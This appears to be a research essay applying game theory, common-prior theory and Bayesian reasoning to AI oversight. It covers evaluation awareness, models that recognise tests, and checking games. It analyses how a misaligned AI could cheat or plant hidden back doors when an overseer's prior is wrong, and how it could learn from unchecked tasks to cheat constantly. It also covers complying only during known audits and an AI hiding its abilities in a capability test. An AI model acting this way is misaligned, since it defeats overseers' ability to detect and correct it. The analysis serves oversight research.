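An AI can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance between when they thought they were being observed and when they did not. It also cites a finding that saying "this may be a test" has little effect on what a model does. High rates of recognition are therefore weak evidence that a model is misaligned. They mainly reduce what an overseer can learn from good behaviour.

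Developers and outside evaluators have begun to discount good results for this reason. Anthropic said it did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, involving acts such as blackmail, because the model had often recognised the tests and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model mentioned tests too often. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models.

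OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Apollo Research also tested the model and, according to Transformer, wrote that, given the model's higher evaluation awareness, "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about whether it was aligned. If an overseer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI is misaligned, and that a misaligned AI would pass every test with 95% probability while an aligned one would always pass, then by Bayes' rule a perfect record lowers her probability of misalignment only to 0.95 / 1.95, or about 49%.

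## Whether learning from human text gives an AI its overseers' prior

An overseer who initially thinks an AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned may still put the chance near 50% after it passes every test. The AI may know her prior without sharing it, and neither prior need be accurate. The games so far have mostly assumed that both players hold the same prior, that it matches the true frequencies, and that both players know it. These are separate assumptions, and training on human text does not support them equally well.

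### Common, correct and known

A common prior can be wrong, but if both players' priors are correct, they are also common, because there is only one set of true frequencies. A player can also know the other's prior exactly without sharing it, as a historian can describe what medieval physicians believed about fevers without believing it. In the same way, an AI trained on human text could model its overseers' beliefs perfectly and still hold different ones.

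An overseer can also be badly wrong about an AI's goals without violating the common-prior assumption. Suppose she thinks that 1% of AI systems are misaligned when the true figure is 50%, and that she thinks so whether she is a careful overseer or a busy one. The AI thinks that 70% of overseers are careful, whatever its own goals are. If both beliefs are common knowledge, multiplying them gives a common prior:

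| | Careful overseer | Busy overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 0.693 | 0.297 |
| Misaligned AI | 0.007 | 0.003 |

A careful overseer's probability of misalignment is 0.007 / 0.70 = 0.01, and a misaligned AI's probability of a careful overseer is 0.007 / 0.01 = 0.7, as required. In general, if the overseer gives AI type a the probability q(a), and the AI gives overseer type o the probability r(o), the common prior is

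μ(o, a) = r(o) × q(a)

This works whenever each player's belief about the other's type is independent of its own type. The AI may know that half of all systems are misaligned, but that makes no difference in this game because it already knows whether it is misaligned itself.

Multiplying no longer works once the overseer runs a test, because her belief then depends on the result. In the opening example, her odds of misalignment were 0.10 / 0.04 = 2.5 after a flag and 0.10 / 0.76, or about 0.13, after a clean result, a ratio of 19. With a common prior, the AI's beliefs must have the same ratio. They did in the example, where a misaligned AI's odds of a flag were 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, which is 19 times an aligned AI's odds of 0.05 / 0.95.

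Now suppose the AI knows the test flags only 20% of misaligned systems. A misaligned AI's odds of a flag are then 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or 4.75 times an aligned AI's. If the overseer still believes the figure is 50%, and all of this is common knowledge, no common prior fits their beliefs. Her estimate of how many systems are misaligned cancels out of the ratio, so its accuracy doesn't affect whether a common prior exists. But the two players must agree on how strongly a flag indicates misalignment, which is a demanding condition when the AI may know better than she does whether it recognises her tests.

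### The argument from shared information

One can still argue that an AI trained on human text will have its overseers' prior. People with the same information have no rational grounds for holding different probabilities. People and AI systems share the information in human text, and training updates the AI on this text roughly as a rational learner would. So before either player learns anything private, both should hold the same probabilities.

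The claim that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities comes from Harsanyi. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) calls it the Harsanyi doctrine and notes that it amounts to assuming equal priors. *Common Priors*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry by Davis and Dixon-Luinenburg, argues similarly that it would be strange if rational beliefs could depend on arbitrary features an agent started with.

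Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let each person have their own preferences but not their own probabilities. The standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. One answer is that a modeller who may choose any priors can explain anything. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, replies that a modeller who may choose any preferences can do the same. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also denies that "anything can happen" once priors differ.

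The economist Robin Hanson answers Morris's comparison in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. He argues that calling an event unlikely is different from saying one cares little about it, so people may not be free to vary their probabilities as they vary their preferences. This is a good reason to think that some priors are unreasonable, but it does not show that only one is reasonable.

Harsanyi thought that rationality could single out one prior, using criteria such as simplicity. Hédoin argues that this fails for social events. Suppose Ann has a method for finding the rational prior. She can apply it to the weather without considering what methods other people use. But Bob's behaviour depends on what Bob believes, so she should rely on the method to predict it only if she expects Bob to use the method too. Similarly, an overseer should rely on such a method to predict an AI's behaviour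 only if they expect the AI to use it.

### The missing prior stage

Economists have also disputed whether a prior describes anything real. Aumann claimed in 1987 that rational players with a common prior will play a correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best by following its own part of a shared random signal. Faruk Gul objected in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) that Aumann's model can be interpreted in two ways, and that neither supports his claim.

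In one interpretation, the prior is what the players believed at a real time before they had private information. But they might have believed different things then, and might not have known each other's beliefs. In the other interpretation, there was never such a time. The players have only their present beliefs, including beliefs about each other's beliefs, and the prior is a notation for summarising them. It is then unclear what it means to assume a common prior.

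According to Hédoin, Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, like the imaginary situations in many other formal arguments. Aumann proved that players have a common prior if they update by Bayes' rule and always hold the same probabilities when they have the same information. Hédoin considers this circular, because the condition about equal information restates the common-prior assumption. Aumann also saw no evidence that people could hold different priors and know it. Hédoin offers sports betting as a counterexample.

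Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, gave the assumption a meaning that does not need an earlier stage. For two players, it roughly requires that they never have different expectations of the same quantity when both expectations are common knowledge. They illustrated this with an example of Gul's about whether it is raining, which works equally well for an AI's goals.

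Suppose the AI knows whether it is misaligned. The overseer puts the probability at either 40% or 50%, and only she knows which. Whatever its goals, the AI thinks these two overseers equally likely. No common prior allows this. If her higher estimate reflected real information, a misaligned AI would expect to face the 50% overseer more often than an aligned AI would. Yet they do not openly disagree about the probability of any single event, because each player's probabilities are partly hidden from the other. The disagreement appears if they consider a contract with these payments:

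| | Overseer at 40% | Overseer at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 0 | 0.22 |
| Aligned AI | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The AI values the contract at 0.11 whichever kind of AI it is, and the overseer values it at 0.12 whichever estimate she has. Both know this, so both would expect to gain from a sale at 0.115. Real players could have beliefs like these if a test result moved the overseer's estimate from 40% to 50% while the AI, having recognised every test, believed the result was unrelated to its goals.

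#### Whether training provides the stage

A language model comes closer than a person does to having a real prior stage. When training ends, its developer has a fixed model that has not yet seen a particular overseer's emails or instructions. The developer can copy this model and question it before deployment.

But in Harsanyi's lottery, the prior comes before the player's type, and a model that has finished training already has its goals. Before training, the network has random weights and hardly any beliefs. The best candidate for a prior stage is after the model has learned to predict text and before further training shapes its goals. Even then, the further training may change its beliefs along with its goals.

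Training gives the AI an earlier stage, but it also leaves open what the overseer believed, because she never began as a blank reader of human text and only later took on her role. Training therefore answers Gul's complaint that no earlier stage existed, at least for the AI, but not his complaint that players at such a stage might have had different priors.

### Where a prior comes from

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) defended common priors in a different way, by asking what people should believe about the origin of their own priors. Standard models cannot represent this question because they treat every player's prior as common knowledge, so no one can be uncertain about a prior or what produced it.

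Hanson therefore added an earlier *pre-prior*, which describes what a person would believe before learning which priors everyone was going to receive. He required each person's prior to be the result of updating the pre-prior on that news. If q is person i's pre-prior and p₁ to pₙ are the priors that everyone receives, then for every event E:

q(E | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

Two astronomers might have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If each thinks their priors were just as likely to have been swapped, whatever the size of the universe, the condition requires their priors to be the same. To keep disagreeing, each must believe that their own prior would have favoured a finite universe only when a finite universe really was more likely. Each must also believe that the other's prior is uninformative about the universe's size, except where it correlates with their own.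 Ordinary genetic inheritance gives neither of them any reason to believe this.

Hanson's condition can be hard to satisfy for an AI that knows its own history. Suppose its developer tossed a coin to choose between two training runs. One run produces a model that gives a certain test a 60% chance of working, and the other produces a model that gives it 40%. To satisfy the condition, the AI would have to believe that the test was more likely to work if the coin landed one way than the other. The coin has nothing to do with the test, so the AI cannot reasonably believe this. The condition does not determine what it should believe instead.

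Hanson's argument is weaker for an AI and its overseer than for two astronomers, because the AI's prior and the overseer's came from such different processes. Each could claim that its own process was more reliable, and Hanson's result allows priors to differ when people disagree in this way about where those priors came from. The AI could not support its claim by saying it has read more, since Hanson counts that as a difference in information.

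The condition may also be too strict. An AI might know that a careless developer would have given it absurd beliefs. To satisfy the condition, it would have to think that those beliefs would then have been right. It seems more reasonable for the AI to conclude that it would have been wrong, and to keep the prior it has.

### What human text can pass on

An overseer has read a tiny fraction of an AI's training text and learned much of what she knows in other ways. She and the AI could still have a common prior, since players with a common prior can have different information. But because their information differs, the argument from shared information works only if text passes on people's priors as well as their knowledge.

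Hédoin quotes the economist Herbert Gintis's view that common priors "are the product of common culture", and an AI trained on a culture's writing might absorb its priors too. Hédoin develops the idea by supposing that people have a common prior when it is common knowledge that they belong to the same community, but concedes that this doesn't explain how membership produces such close agreement. It is also doubtful that an overseer could know that an AI belongs to the community in the relevant sense. In a survey by He and colleagues, respondents wrongly expected GPT-4o to choose much as people do.

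Another common justification is that enough shared experience will remove any initial differences in belief. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) examines this claim with a model of Bayesian learning. It shows that if people are even slightly unsure how the evidence relates to the truth, they can still disagree widely however much evidence they see.

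Suppose 70% of the people who write about some question answer yes. This could happen if the answer is yes and writers are right 70% of the time, or if the answer is no and writers are right only 30% of the time. Two readers each start out giving "yes" a probability of 50%, but one is 90% sure that writers are right 70% of the time rather than 30%, and the other is only 60% sure. After reading everything, the first gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the second gives it 60%, and more of the same text won't bring them closer. An AI and its overseer could likewise read the same articles about whether AI systems are trustworthy and reach different conclusions because they trust the writers to different degrees.

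### Priors elicited from language models

The remaining step in the argument is that training leaves a model with the beliefs of a rational reader. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried to measure GPT-4's priors with a method that psychologists use on people. For example, they told the model a man's age and asked how long he would live, then chose a new age at random between 1 and the model's answer and asked again. They ran 100 chains of these questions, each 12 rounds long. If every answer is a random draw from the model's posterior, the answers in a long enough chain will follow its prior.

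GPT-4's priors resembled people's in all three areas that Zhu and Griffiths tested: the strength of causes, the bias of coins, and six everyday quantities, such as the length of poems and the baking time of cakes. The most common values matched for all six quantities. Zhu and Griffiths compared the distributions by eye because they had the human results only as published figures.

GPT-4 and people differed most on how long pharaohs reigned. People overestimate the reigns because they apply modern expectations about lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's answers were more accurate. Human text includes what historians have found as well as what most people assume, so a model trained on it can learn a prior that differs from most people's because it is more accurate.

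*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that the method can also produce a "false prior". In the coin task, the model sees the results of ten tosses and predicts the number of heads in another 100. The experimenter then simulates ten new tosses of a coin with the predicted bias, and the cycle repeats. If the model has no prior and just repeats the proportion it saw, ten tosses will eventually come up all heads or all tails by chance, and every later round will give the same result. The final answers will be 0% in some chains and 100% in the others, which looks like a belief that coins are completely biased. Zhu and Griffiths had found much the same pattern and interpreted it as GPT-4's prior.

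Cui and Yu checked for this by varying the starting point, which should not affect a real prior. They tested six models, though not the original GPT-4:

- GPT-4o-mini's final answers depended on the starting point, about as much as the copying rule predicts.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers centred on 50% from every starting point, and those of Llama 3.1 70B leaned towards tails.
- On life expectancy, every model settled on a similar distribution wherever it started, so that earlier result holds up.

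Claude and Llama presumably learned from much of the same public text, yet their expectations differed on the coin task. This is evidence against the argument from shared information.

There may also be no single human prior for a model to learn. Zhu and Griffiths used their method to ask GPT-4 when superhuman AI would arrive, and the median answer was 2042. They note that experts surveyed in 2022 gave a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2060, while experts surveyed a year later gave a 50% chance by 2047. Text from those two years contains both forecasts, and an overseer might hold either or neither.

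The method assumes that a model's answers approximate Bayesian inference, and Zhu and Griffiths accept that this needs more study. Neither paper elicited beliefs about an AI's goals or an overseer's tests, which are the beliefs that matter in the games above. Developers also train models further to give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. A highly rated answer can be false, so this training might change the beliefs of even a model that had learned perfectly from text.

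### Whether disagreement reveals different priors

An overseer might hope to find out whether an AI shares her prior by comparing opinions with it. The basis for this is Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem. If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal, even if they rest on different information.

To prove this, let K be everything that is common knowledge between the two. If it is common knowledge that the overseer's probability for the event is 0.3, then it is 0.3 for every piece of information she could have received consistent with K. The prior's probability for the event given K is the average over those cases, so it is also 0.3. By the same reasoning, the AI's probability must equal the prior's probability given K, which is 0.3.

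Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. One person sees it land heads once, and the other sees it land tails once, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they share these probabilities, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, the inference is harder, because a probability of 2/3 could come from one head or from three heads and a tail. One exchange may then not be enough, but by Aumann's result they will reach the same probability if they keep exchanging their revised ones.

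If two people report their probabilities honestly, trust each other and still disagree, it seems their priors must differ. Aumann pointed out that ordinary disagreements do not prove this, because each person may suspect the other of reasoning badly. If an AI's goals are in doubt, it may also be lying, so an overseer who cannot reach agreement with it does not know whether its prior is different, its reasoning is poor or its reports are false. She would learn little more from agreement, since an AI that can predict her opinion can also repeat it.

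#### Measuring beliefs about beliefs

Asking about higher-order beliefs does not solve the problem either. By the theorem of Lipman described earlier, players with different priors can usually match players with a common prior at any finite number of levels. His example had two people who gave an asset's low value probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, with no private information. His construction is easiest to see with eight equally likely cards. The asset has its low value if Nature draws one of the cards L1 to L4 and its high value if she draws one of H1 to H4. Each person learns only which group the card is in:

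| | Groups |
|---|---|
| Owner | L1, L2, H1 / L3, L4, H2 / H3, H4 |
| Other person | L1, H1, H2 / L2, H3, H4 / L3, L4 |

Suppose the card is L1. The owner's group has two low cards out of three, so the owner's probability for the low value is 2/3. The other person's is 1/3. Each also knows the other's probability, because the other's probability would be the same for every card they think possible. So far, this matches the case with different priors. But the owner thinks the card might be L2. In that case the other person would think it might be H3 or H4, and that the owner might therefore be certain of the high value. So the owner is not sure that the other person knows the owner's probability. Doubling the number of cards moves this discrepancy one level further away.

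Even at low levels, a common prior does rule out one combination of beliefs, in which a player is certain of something and also certain that the other player gives it no probability. If an overseer is sure that a model cannot recognise her tests, but the model can and knows she is sure it can't, no common prior could produce their beliefs. The same is true if the AI has a goal to which she gives no probability, and it knows this. An AI with very accurate knowledge of its overseer could therefore be in a better position than she is to see that they do not share a prior.

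Lipman's result doesn't make the common-prior assumption harmless because, as he points out, players whose beliefs match to a high level can still behave very differently depending on whether they have a common prior.

### The cost of reaching agreement

If the priors do differ, an overseer and an AI might still come to agree by talking. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers a common prior unlikely even between two humans and calculates how much communication agreement takes without one. The two players want their estimates of some quantity to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of possible states of the task is D. Ignoring constant factors, the number of messages they need is at most:

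| | Messages |
|---|---|
| With a common prior (an earlier result by Scott Aaronson) | 1/(δε²) |
| Without a common prior | D + 1/(ε²δ²) |

The size of the task can matter a great deal, but only if the AI and its overseers lack a common prior. A task with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, and one with 40 has about a trillion.

In Nayebi's procedure, the players exchange estimates, and each message lets the recipient rule out some states. They continue until some common prior fits both players' beliefs, then use that prior to finish. The proof assumes that as long as they disagree, some message will give one of them new information. This fails in Lipman's original example, where neither person has private information to share, so the two stay at 2/3 and 1/3 however long they talk. The bound is therefore better read as applying only to disagreements that more information can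 settle.

Human text may reduce the amount of communication needed even if it does not give the AI exactly its overseers' prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) measures the distance ν between two priors, which is zero when they are the same. For one broad class of procedures, the players sometimes need to exchange at least on the order of Dν + log(1/ε) bits, where D is the size of the task. Halving ν therefore halves the first term of this minimum.

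A common prior is also not enough to make agreement practical when the players have limited computing power. For two such players who share a prior and accept an error of one half, Nayebi's upper bound on the number of calculations far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. The bound is for a method that makes the players closely imitate ideal reasoners, and other methods might need far fewer calculations.

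### Choosing an AI's prior

A developer could try to avoid the problem by choosing the AI's prior, since developers select the training data and can train or instruct a model to reason from particular probabilities. Two companies whose AI systems will negotiate with each other could agree on a prior for both. If an overseer gave an AI her own beliefs about how well her tests work, the two would have a common prior on that question, even if those beliefs were wrong.

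The developer would have trouble confirming that training had given the model her prior. The model might learn to state her probabilities but act on others, much as the models in AuditBench learned to deny their hidden habits. An AI that learned how it got its prior would also have a reason to doubt it. If the developer chose the prior for convenience, her choice is no more connected to the truth than the coin toss between two training runs, and by Hanson's condition the AI should not keep that prior.

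## Predictions and oversight rules when priors differ

An AI might drop a prior its developer chose, or never share its overseer's prior. How much this changes the checking game's predictions depends on which belief is wrong and who knows about the error.

In that game, a careful overseer loses 1 when she checks and 10 when cheating goes undetected. A misaligned AI gains 1 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 3 if she catches it. When 40% of AIs are misaligned and she makes no commitment, a misaligned AI that knows she is careful cheats a quarter of the time. She checks a quarter of her tasks and loses 1 on average. The cases below mostly change only what the players believe.

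### A wrong prior that the AI knows

Suppose the overseer thinks that only 5% of AIs are misaligned, and the AI knows this. Even if every misaligned AI cheated on every task, she would expect a check to save her only 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, which is less than it costs. She therefore never checks, and a misaligned AI always cheats. She expects to lose 0.5 per task, but because 40% of AIs are actually misaligned, she loses 10 × 0.4 = 4 on average.

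Her prior is wrong, but the common-prior assumption still holds because her estimate does not depend on her own type. A modeller who used 0.05 in the standard analysis would predict both players' behaviour correctly, and would make an error only if they also used 0.05 to calculate her losses.

The same calculation works for other priors, as long as the AI knows them. If she assigns misalignment a probability m above 0.1, a misaligned AI cheats with probability 1/(10m), which leaves her indifferent between checking and not checking.

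| Her probability of misalignment | She checks | Misaligned AI cheats | Loss she expects | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Never | Always | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 0.4 (correct) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.625 |

An overseer who overestimates the probability of misalignment does better than one who is right, because the AI has to cheat less to keep her from checking every task. She benefits only if the AI knows how suspicious she is. If the AI thought her estimate was 0.4 and cheated a quarter of the time, an overseer whose estimate was actually 0.8 would expect cheating on 20% of her tasks, check them all and lose 1.

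### A prior that the AI misjudges

Now suppose her probability is 0.05 but the AI is certain it is 0.4. The AI expects her to check a quarter of her tasks. If it plays its part in the equilibrium it expects, it cheats a quarter of the time. She never checks, so she loses 10 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 1 per task, which is 3 less than if the AI had known her prior.

This prediction is fragile because an AI that expects a check a quarter of the time is indifferent between cheating and complying, so its beliefs give it no reason to cheat exactly a quarter of the time. In the original equilibrium, that cheating rate also keeps the overseer indifferent between checking and not checking, but this overseer would not check however often the AI cheated. Her loss could be anywhere from 0 to 4, depending on what the AI does.

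This case breaks the common-prior assumption if the overseer knows about the AI's mistake, because she is certain of something she knows the AI has ruled out. If she does not know, a common prior could fit their beliefs only by assigning the actual situation zero probability.

### An open disagreement about checks

So far, a check has always found cheating whenever it occurred. Suppose instead that the overseer thinks a check finds cheating with probability 0.9, the AI thinks the probability is 0.1, and their disagreement is common knowledge. Both accept that 40% of AIs are misaligned.

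The AI estimates that cheating is worth 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6 even if she checks every task, so a misaligned AI always cheats. She estimates that a check then saves her 10 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 3.6, so she always checks. If both players put the probability at 0.9, cheating would be worth 1 − 3.6c to the AI when she checks with probability c, and a check would save her 3.6q when a misaligned AI cheats with probability q. In equilibrium, c and q would both be 1/3.6 = 5/18, or about 28%.

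If the overseer is right about her checks, she loses 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 per task, compared with about 1.1 if the AI had agreed with her. If the AI is right, she loses 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, more than if she never checked.

By Aumann's agreement theorem, players with a common prior cannot openly disagree like this. Replacing their estimates with a compromise would not repair the analysis either. A shared estimate would allow constant cheating and constant checking only if it were exactly 0.25, and at that value one player would be indifferent about cheating and the other about checking.

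Dekel and colleagues prove a result that explains why a wrong belief about misalignment is easier to handle. In two-player games with *private values*, each player's payoff depends only on its own type and on what both players do. Letting the players' priors differ adds no new equilibria in these games, provided that the players agree on which types are possible. The result covers disagreement about how common each type is, because an overseer loses 10 from undetected cheating whatever the AI's reasons for it. It does not extend to disagreement about whether checks work, because that is a fact about the world that affects both players' payoffs.

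### What players must know to be in equilibrium

In the open disagreement, each player correctly predicts the other's behaviour without a common prior. This is possible because Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for two players require only that each player know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know what the other expects them to do.

For the proof, suppose the overseer thinks the AI might cheat. She knows its payoffs, knows that it is rational and knows what it expects of her, so cheating must be a best response to that expectation. The same argument applies to every action the AI thinks she might take. Each player therefore expects only best responses from the other, so their expectations form an equilibrium, and the proof needs no assumption about their priors.

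The conditions are stronger than they seem, because they exclude an AI that misjudges its overseer's prior. Dekel and Gul point out in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that two people can both be certain of something false, but not when it concerns their own expectations. Nobody is mistaken about what they themselves expect, so if both players are certain of both sets of expectations, each must be right about the other's.

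The overseer also does not know the AI's payoffs, because she does not know whether it is aligned. If Nature really draws the AI's type after the players have formed their expectations, we can apply the theorem before the draw, with expectations about what each type would do. Dekel and Gul know of no similar result for games in which the earlier stage is only a modelling device. The theorem therefore gives weaker support to Bayesian equilibrium than it first appears to when training has already fixed the AI's goals.

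Aumann and Brandenburger use the example of a customer buying a car to show how one person might know what another expects. She knows the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows those statistics, so she knows what he expects of her. An AI could be in the customer's position if it had read its developer's reports on how often similar models misbehave. The theorem requires each side to know what the other expects, but an overseer has no equivalent source for what the AI expects of her.

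With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger's result requires a common prior and common knowledge of the players' expectations. In one of their examples, two people play matching pennies, where each shows heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. A third person can take 2 for certain or bet on a match, which pays 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise. Everyone expects each coin to show heads half the time, but the third person thinks the coins are related and will match with probability 0.75. He bets, expecting 2.25. All of this is common knowledge, but it is not an equilibrium, because equilibrium treats the two players' choices as independent. The coins would then match only half the time, and the bet would be worth 1.5, less than the certain 2. An overseer who uses one AI to monitor another is in a three-player game, so disagreement about whether the two AIs'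 behaviour is related could matter in the same way.

### What experience can correct

Players might also reach stable behaviour by learning from repeated play. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does best given beliefs that fit what it observes. Dekel and colleagues' formal definition also requires each player to be right about how often it is each of its own types, but it doesn't restrict the beliefs a player started with. Which errors last therefore depends on what players can observe. Their beliefs about Nature's draws must be correct if they see the draws after each round, but any belief can last if they see nothing.

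#### The case against equilibrium with differing priors

Dekel and colleagues use an example to show why players who learn to predict each other's strategies rarely still disagree about Nature. Nature chooses left or right with equal probability, and one player sees the choice and always announces it. Two other players don't see it, and each can take a certain payoff of 0.75 or gamble for a payoff of 1. One wins the gamble if the first player says "left", and the other wins if that player says "right". If each believes that their winning side has a probability of 0.9, both gamble in the Nash equilibrium.

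The gamblers' disagreement would not last if the game were repeated. They would hear "left" half the time, see that gambling was worth 0.5, and take the safe option. If they could not hear what the first player said, their disagreement could last, but they would also have no way to learn that player's strategy.

Dekel and colleagues also object on grounds of consistency. If an indifferent player replaced Nature and made the same random choices, everyone in a Nash equilibrium would have to know this player's strategy, so the disagreement would disappear even though the game was otherwise the same. They accept that players who reach equilibrium by reasoning might keep different priors, which could apply to an AI. But they doubt that players can work out which equilibrium to expect by reasoning alone when there are several.

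As an exception, players can go on disagreeing about facts that neither knows if they see each other's actions but not their own payoffs, and are right about how common each type is. The overseer and AI who disagree about checks could do so if they always learned whether the other had cheated or checked, but never whether a check had caught anything. However, an AI normally learns when an overseer has caught it. If the overseer is right, the AI is caught in nine out of ten attempts and soon has to revise its estimate of 0.1. The prediction of constant cheating and constant checking is therefore best read as applying to early play.

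#### The overseer who never checks

Whether an overseer's mistaken 5% estimate can last depends on whether she ever discovers the cheating she did not check for. If every hidden back door eventually caused damage she could trace, she would find cheating on 40% of her tasks and have to give up her estimate. Another of Dekel and colleagues' results shows that, with private values, players who see each other's actions can settle only into an equilibrium for the correct prior. Her loss would then fall from 4 to 1.

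If the back doors stay hidden, she sees nothing, as she expected, so her belief fits all her evidence. She never checks, which is the best response to that belief, and she can lose 4 per task indefinitely without learning that she is wrong.

The AI, meanwhile, gets evidence about the overseer on every task. Suppose it starts certain that her probability is 0.4, and so expects her to check a quarter of the time. At that rate, the chance of 20 tasks without a check is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. If the AI can see afterwards whether she checked, and learns from such a run, it would start cheating every time. Experience would thus remove the error that protected the overseer but not the one that harms her. An AI with no memory of earlier tasks could not count her checks itself, but it might learn the same thing if its training data or instructions included records of those tasks.

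A player can be wrong indefinitely while others in the same role know better. In a variant that Dekel and colleagues analyse, one type of player does best to try a risky option whatever the odds, and so learns that the odds are good. The other type believes the odds are bad and never tries it. Players of this second type stay ignorant if their type never changes, but everyone learns if each person is sometimes one type and sometimes the other. Careful and busy overseers could differ in this way. A busy overseer who never finds checks worthwhile would learn from a few less busy weeks, or from a careful colleague's results.

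An overseer could also make surprise checks purely to learn. Ten checks on ten different systems would lower her payoff by 10, about what she loses on two or three tasks when misaligned AIs always cheat. If 40% of the systems were misaligned and cheated, the chance of finding nothing would be 0.6^10, or 0.6%. But an overseer who is sure of her 5% estimate sees no reason to run these checks, and an AI that knew about them in advance could comply until they were over.

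Checking does not help if the checks are poor. Suppose she thinks they find 90% of cheating when they really find 10%, and misaligned AIs always cheat. She finds cheating on 4% of the tasks she checks. Unless she can see what her checks missed, she will conclude that the true rate is about 4.4%, so the poor checks make the AI look safer than it is. Another check would then seem to save her only 0.4, so she stops checking.

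### Predictions from rationality alone

A modeller who doubts that the players know each other's strategies can assume less. A rational player never uses a *strictly dominated* strategy, which is one that does worse than some other strategy whatever the other players do. The modeller can therefore delete all such strategies, then delete any that are strictly dominated in the smaller game, and repeat until no dominated strategies remain. In two-player games, the remaining strategies are called *rationalizable*.

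According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), players who are rational and have a common belief that all of them are rational choose strategies that survive this process. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently proposed rationalizability in 1984. When players have private types, the modeller applies the process to each type separately, using that type's own beliefs.

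The table shows the predictions for the checking game if the players also know each other's payoffs and priors, except where noted.

| Beliefs | Overseer | Misaligned AI | Her average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both put misalignment at 0.4 | Anything | Anything | 0 to 4 |
| She puts it at 0.05 and the AI knows | Never checks | Always cheats | 4 |
| She puts it at 0.05 and the AI thinks 0.4 | Never checks | Anything | 0 to 4 |
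| They disagree about checks, 0.9 against 0.1 | Always checks | Always cheats | 1.4 or 4.6 |

Rationalizability rules out no actions when the players share a correct prior, because every action is a best response to some expectation. It gives a definite prediction when a player's own beliefs leave only one sensible action. For example, an overseer with a prior of 0.05 should not check, no matter what she expects the AI to do. To exploit her, the AI needs to know her prior and payoffs and believe that she is rational, but it does not need to predict what she expects it to do.

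Dekel and Gul describe games in which players see private signals before they act and may have different priors about how those signals are related. The strategies they can play in equilibrium are exactly the rationalizable ones, so a modeller who allows every possible disagreement about the signals can predict only what follows from rationality alone. A common prior about the signals narrows the predictions to Aumann's correlated equilibria.

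Common belief in rationality is itself a strong assumption about people under pressure. An overseer might check on the AI out of habit even though her beliefs give her no reason to. An AI that expected her to be perfectly rational would then cheat and be caught. GPT-4o tended to expect such rationality of people in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

### Modelling beliefs about beliefs

Another approach is to write down what each player thinks the game is. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) does this with influence diagrams, graphs that show the chance events, decisions and payoffs in a situation, and what each player sees before deciding. Normally, all the players know the correct diagram. Here, each player instead has beliefs about which diagram is correct, and each diagram also specifies the players' beliefs, so players can have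 beliefs about each other's beliefs.

In their main example, a human tests whether an AI reports its abilities honestly. The AI has high ability with probability 0.1 and low ability with probability 0.9. The human can see which it is, and wants to deploy the AI only if its report is true. The AI mistakenly thinks this is a test for dangerous abilities, that the human can see only its report, and that she will deploy only weak systems. It wants to be deployed and thinks its version of the game is common knowledge. The human knows both the real game and what the AI believes.

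No common prior fits these beliefs. The AI gives the real game a probability of zero in every situation, so a common prior would also have to give it zero, but the human is certain of the real game. Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook's remark that belief systems with a common prior form a set of measure zero, which roughly means that a belief system chosen at random would almost never have one. This is compatible with Lipman's result, which matches players' beliefs only up to a finite level.

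Given its beliefs, the AI does best by always reporting low ability. A highly capable AI would then hide its abilities and the human would refuse to deploy it, although this outcome is not an equilibrium of either the real game or the one the AI believes it is playing.

A Nash equilibrium still exists when both games are part of one larger model, but it can require the AI to expect random behaviour from a human it considers rational. The human is certain that the imagined game is not taking place, so any plan for it is a best response for her, including deploying at random.

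Foxabbott and colleagues therefore limit the beliefs to a finite number of levels and work upwards from the lowest. In their solution, the AI thinks that the human expects an honest report and will therefore deploy only systems that report low ability, so it always reports low ability. The real human foresees this and deploys only systems whose report is true, which means she deploys the weak AI and rejects the strong one. Her expected payoff is 0.9, compared with 1 if the AI had understood the test and reported honestly.

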